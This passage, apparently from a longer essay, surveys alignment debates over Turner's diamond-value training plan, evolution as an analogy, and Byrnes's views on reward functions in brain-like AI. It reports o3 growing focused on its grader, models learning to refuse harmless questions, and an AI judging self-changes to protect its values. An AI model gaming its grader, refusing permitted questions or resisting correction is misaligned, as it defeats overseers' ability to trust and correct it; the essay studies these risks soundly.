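Turner claimed that more mistakes would gradually weaken the value, and random mistakes do roughly that. But if the trainers always make the same mistake, the entire value moves to the wrong feature, and the AI values a rough diamond no more than a chair. Pope expected a mixture, in which the AI has many overlapping ideas of a diamond and prefers polished ones to raw slabs. The rule produces such a mixture partway through training, before the values settle.

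Later experiments support the commenter's point about patterned mistakes. Yue and Vance's models learned to refuse questions about the capitals of former states because a judge had wrongly rejected answers to such questions. Turner had also predicted that an AI would learn to value reward itself only after it valued other things, and only weakly. o3's focus on its grader did grow during training, but it was strong by the end. However, o3 is not a clean test of his plan, because all of a language model's rewards come through a grader, while Turner's robot finds a diamond every time it is rewarded.

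The commenter also pointed out that nothing in the plan rewards making diamonds. The AI might want only to be near them, and could even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. Turner thought a general urge to acquire would carry over to making them. As an example, he said he likes the idea of building vast solar collectors around stars, though he has never been rewarded for building one.

### What the values turn into

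Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that the plan would produce a general intelligence. He argued that training a robot on diamonds would make it steer towards diamonds without particularly teaching it to think. If the trainers added tasks that require thought, the rewards would also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his mazes and chess games do require thought. He expected reward to rearrange skills that the AI had already learned from prediction and imitation, much as a simple formula can beat an expert who looks at the right factors but weighs them badly. He agreed that the AI would also form other values during training.

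Soares also thought that the diamond-like goals would be a jumble, including glitter, stylishly cut stones and closeness to diamonds. Turner agreed that this was one of the main ways his plan could fail. But he asked why such goals would replace a goal about diamonds rather than exist alongside it, and he thought fairly simple measures might solve the problem.

They disagree most deeply about what happens when the AI thinks about its own values. Soares gave the example that most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one but could drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this might decide to care about people out of sight, or might decide that the reluctance to kill face to face was a quirk. He argued that the strength of the feelings doesn't predict which, since a faint unease about mocking one's opponents can outlast a strong enjoyment of it. The values that survive would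 therefore depend on details of the reflection that the trainers don't control. Turner replied that an AI motivated mainly by diamonds would judge every proposed change to itself by how many diamonds it would lead to, and would reject changes that led to fewer. He granted that reflection can remove a value, but said that one way it does so is through conflict with stronger values, which researchers could study.

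In his reply, he assumes that the liking for diamonds plays a part in the AI's reflection. One reader thought that the values closest to the AI's planning, such as a liking for power or discovery, would have the advantage. The reader compared the others to an urge to eat ice cream, which most people plan around and don't regard as part of their morality. Turner's curriculum strengthens the liking for diamonds in every task partly to prevent this, but he still counts the problem among his open questions. He also doesn't know what happens to "being near diamonds" when an AI that took itself for a robot learns that it is running on a server farm, a smaller version of Ingrid's trouble with God.

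Another comment concerned Turner's reliance on the AI's first values crowding out later rivals. The commenter pointed out that in very large networks each training step changes each connection only slightly and strengthens everything that contributed to a good result, so the first value to form might have little advantage. However, larger networks also train on more data, which could restore that advantage. The commenter was very uncertain about the net effect.

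Soares also objected that the institute had invented the diamond problem to find out how to aim a mind at one exact target, and that nobody would learn how to do that from a method that relied on luck to produce some care for diamonds. Turner said he had never claimed to produce a pure diamond maximiser, which he thinks is an unnatural thing for a mind to be. A person, for example, can care about dogs without wanting as many dogs as possible.

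### Evolution as a rival comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares still consider evolution the more telling comparison. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that what training selects for doesn't determine in any simple way what the trained system will want. People evolved a taste for sweet things because sugar provides energy, and then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy.

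Opponents of the comparison argue that evolution works differently from AI training. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, described how the animals in a generation together take billions of learning steps, then die and lose everything they learned, passing on only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. Training an AI is more like one animal's lifetime, since each step builds on the last. Pope was arguing against a claim about sudden leaps in ability, but the difference also matters for values, because evolution could shape a living person's values only through the genome, while trainers adjust the network itself.

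Some people also deny that evolution failed so badly. One reader argued that even with contraception and education, most people still have children, as if they valued it for its own sake, though nobody was trying to make them. Another answered that birth rates fall as people get richer and better educated, and that a population below replacement tends towards extinction. Neither fact is much evidence about a machine whose trainers watch and correct its behaviour, and the comparison with a human lifetime also has gaps.

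### How people and machines differ

One alignment researcher suspected that people are decent to each other because they grow up with roughly similar power. People don't treat animals nearly as well, and a child who could destroy anyone who crossed him might not grow up to be kind. This counts against applying the human evidence to machines, because the machines that worry researchers would be much stronger than the people they are supposed to care about. A vegan reader replied that some people do care about far weaker creatures, and that engineers need to copy only those people. Someone else remarked that cargo planes fly on the same principles as birds, though no bird can lift a ton. The vegan reader's reply shows that great power doesn't rule out care. But vegans developed their care in a world where they depended on other people, and nobody knows whether the same upbringing would work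 without that dependence.

People also never stop learning, whereas most AI systems learn very little after release. This protects a machine's values from extinction, since they can't fade from a network that no longer changes, but it also means that nothing corrects them. A parent who has mistaken a daughter's cheerfulness for health will sooner or later find out and pay closer attention to other signs, but a released model repeats its mistake until its makers retrain it. Machines that keep learning could be corrected in this way, but their values could also fade. Turner's plan relies on the AI to protect its own values by testing each update on copies of itself. A summary of Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists continual learning and the design of the reward function among the unsolved problems.

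Engineers can write an AI's reward function themselves, which gives them one advantage over parents. In his reply to Miller, Byrnes notes that parents have no direct access to their children's reward centres and can't read their thoughts. Programmers could give themselves a button that delivers reward. If they also had perfect insight into the AI's thoughts and pressed the button at the right moments, he thinks they would eventually get an aligned AI. But evolution has already supplied a child's reward function, including whatever makes other people's feelings matter to the child, while engineers have to write the AI's from scratch.

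Byrnes thinks this gap is decisive for machines that learn mainly by reinforcement, as he believes brains do. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he asks why people don't always pursue power ruthlessly. He rejects shard theory's explanation, among others, and credits Approval Reward, the drive he also uses to explain pride. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he defends the prediction that a superintelligence built on brain-like reinforcement learning would lack this restraint. In July 2026, he published an FAQ whose title called reinforcement learning and search "a terrifying way to build AGI".

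Byrnes has also begun to ask whether engineers could supply the missing drives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* asks what code a team should write for the reward function if it already had a powerful brain-like AI that was indifferent to human welfare. Byrnes hasn't found an answer. He told one reader that he has "strong concerns" about giving a machine Approval Reward, but no proof that it would fail. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses the general approach and predicts that neuroscience will show how the brain's hardwired part trains the part that learns.

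Some of Byrnes's readers think he overstates the importance of the innate part. One argued that people learn most of their concern for others, so a machine could acquire it without an exact copy of the human reward function, especially if engineers also controlled everything it saw. The reader added that totalitarian states would constantly use that much control over people's information and rewards if they had it. Another reader was more pessimistic than Byrnes and doubted that any single reward would be safe for a very capable system to pursue without limit. The experiments so far favour Byrnes on one point. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, agents that could see their partner's hunger didn't help until the researchers added the partner's need to their reward. Those agents were tiny, though, and had not been trained on text.

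Unlike children, language models start with an enormous amount of human writing. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes says that when a language model does something skilful, it is almost entirely because a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances, whereas a brain-like AI would be following a plan that its past rewards made it want to carry out. Pretraining therefore makes decent machines more plausible, but it weakens the case that reward makes them decent. A model that comforts a grieving user may be imitating people who cared, without caring itself.

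Pretraining removes one of Turner's worries. He wanted to be sure that the AI would have a concept of a diamond before any reward arrived, and a present-day language model can describe a diamond's crystal structure, price and uses. But Yue and Vance's models also knew the capitals they learned to refuse to name. Having the right concept makes it possible for reward to attach to it, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Developers who add a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining also move the model away from Byrnes's picture of imitation and towards the kind of system he fears.

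People differ widely in how much they care about others. Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to weak approval and sympathy rewards. If he is right, a few differences in innate settings can remove most of a person's concern for others, even in someone who grew up with affectionate parents and ordinary schools. That counts against the idea that reward and a good environment are enough to make people care. The variation also lets researchers compare people who came to care with people who didn't and look for what differed.

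The variation is more dangerous for machines than for people. Suppose that one child in a hundred grows up without sympathy, and that training fails at the same rate. A town of a hundred families can usually cope with one such neighbour, because the others will notice and restrain him. But a company trains one model and runs a million copies of it. The copies all share the result of that training, so there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that none of them care.
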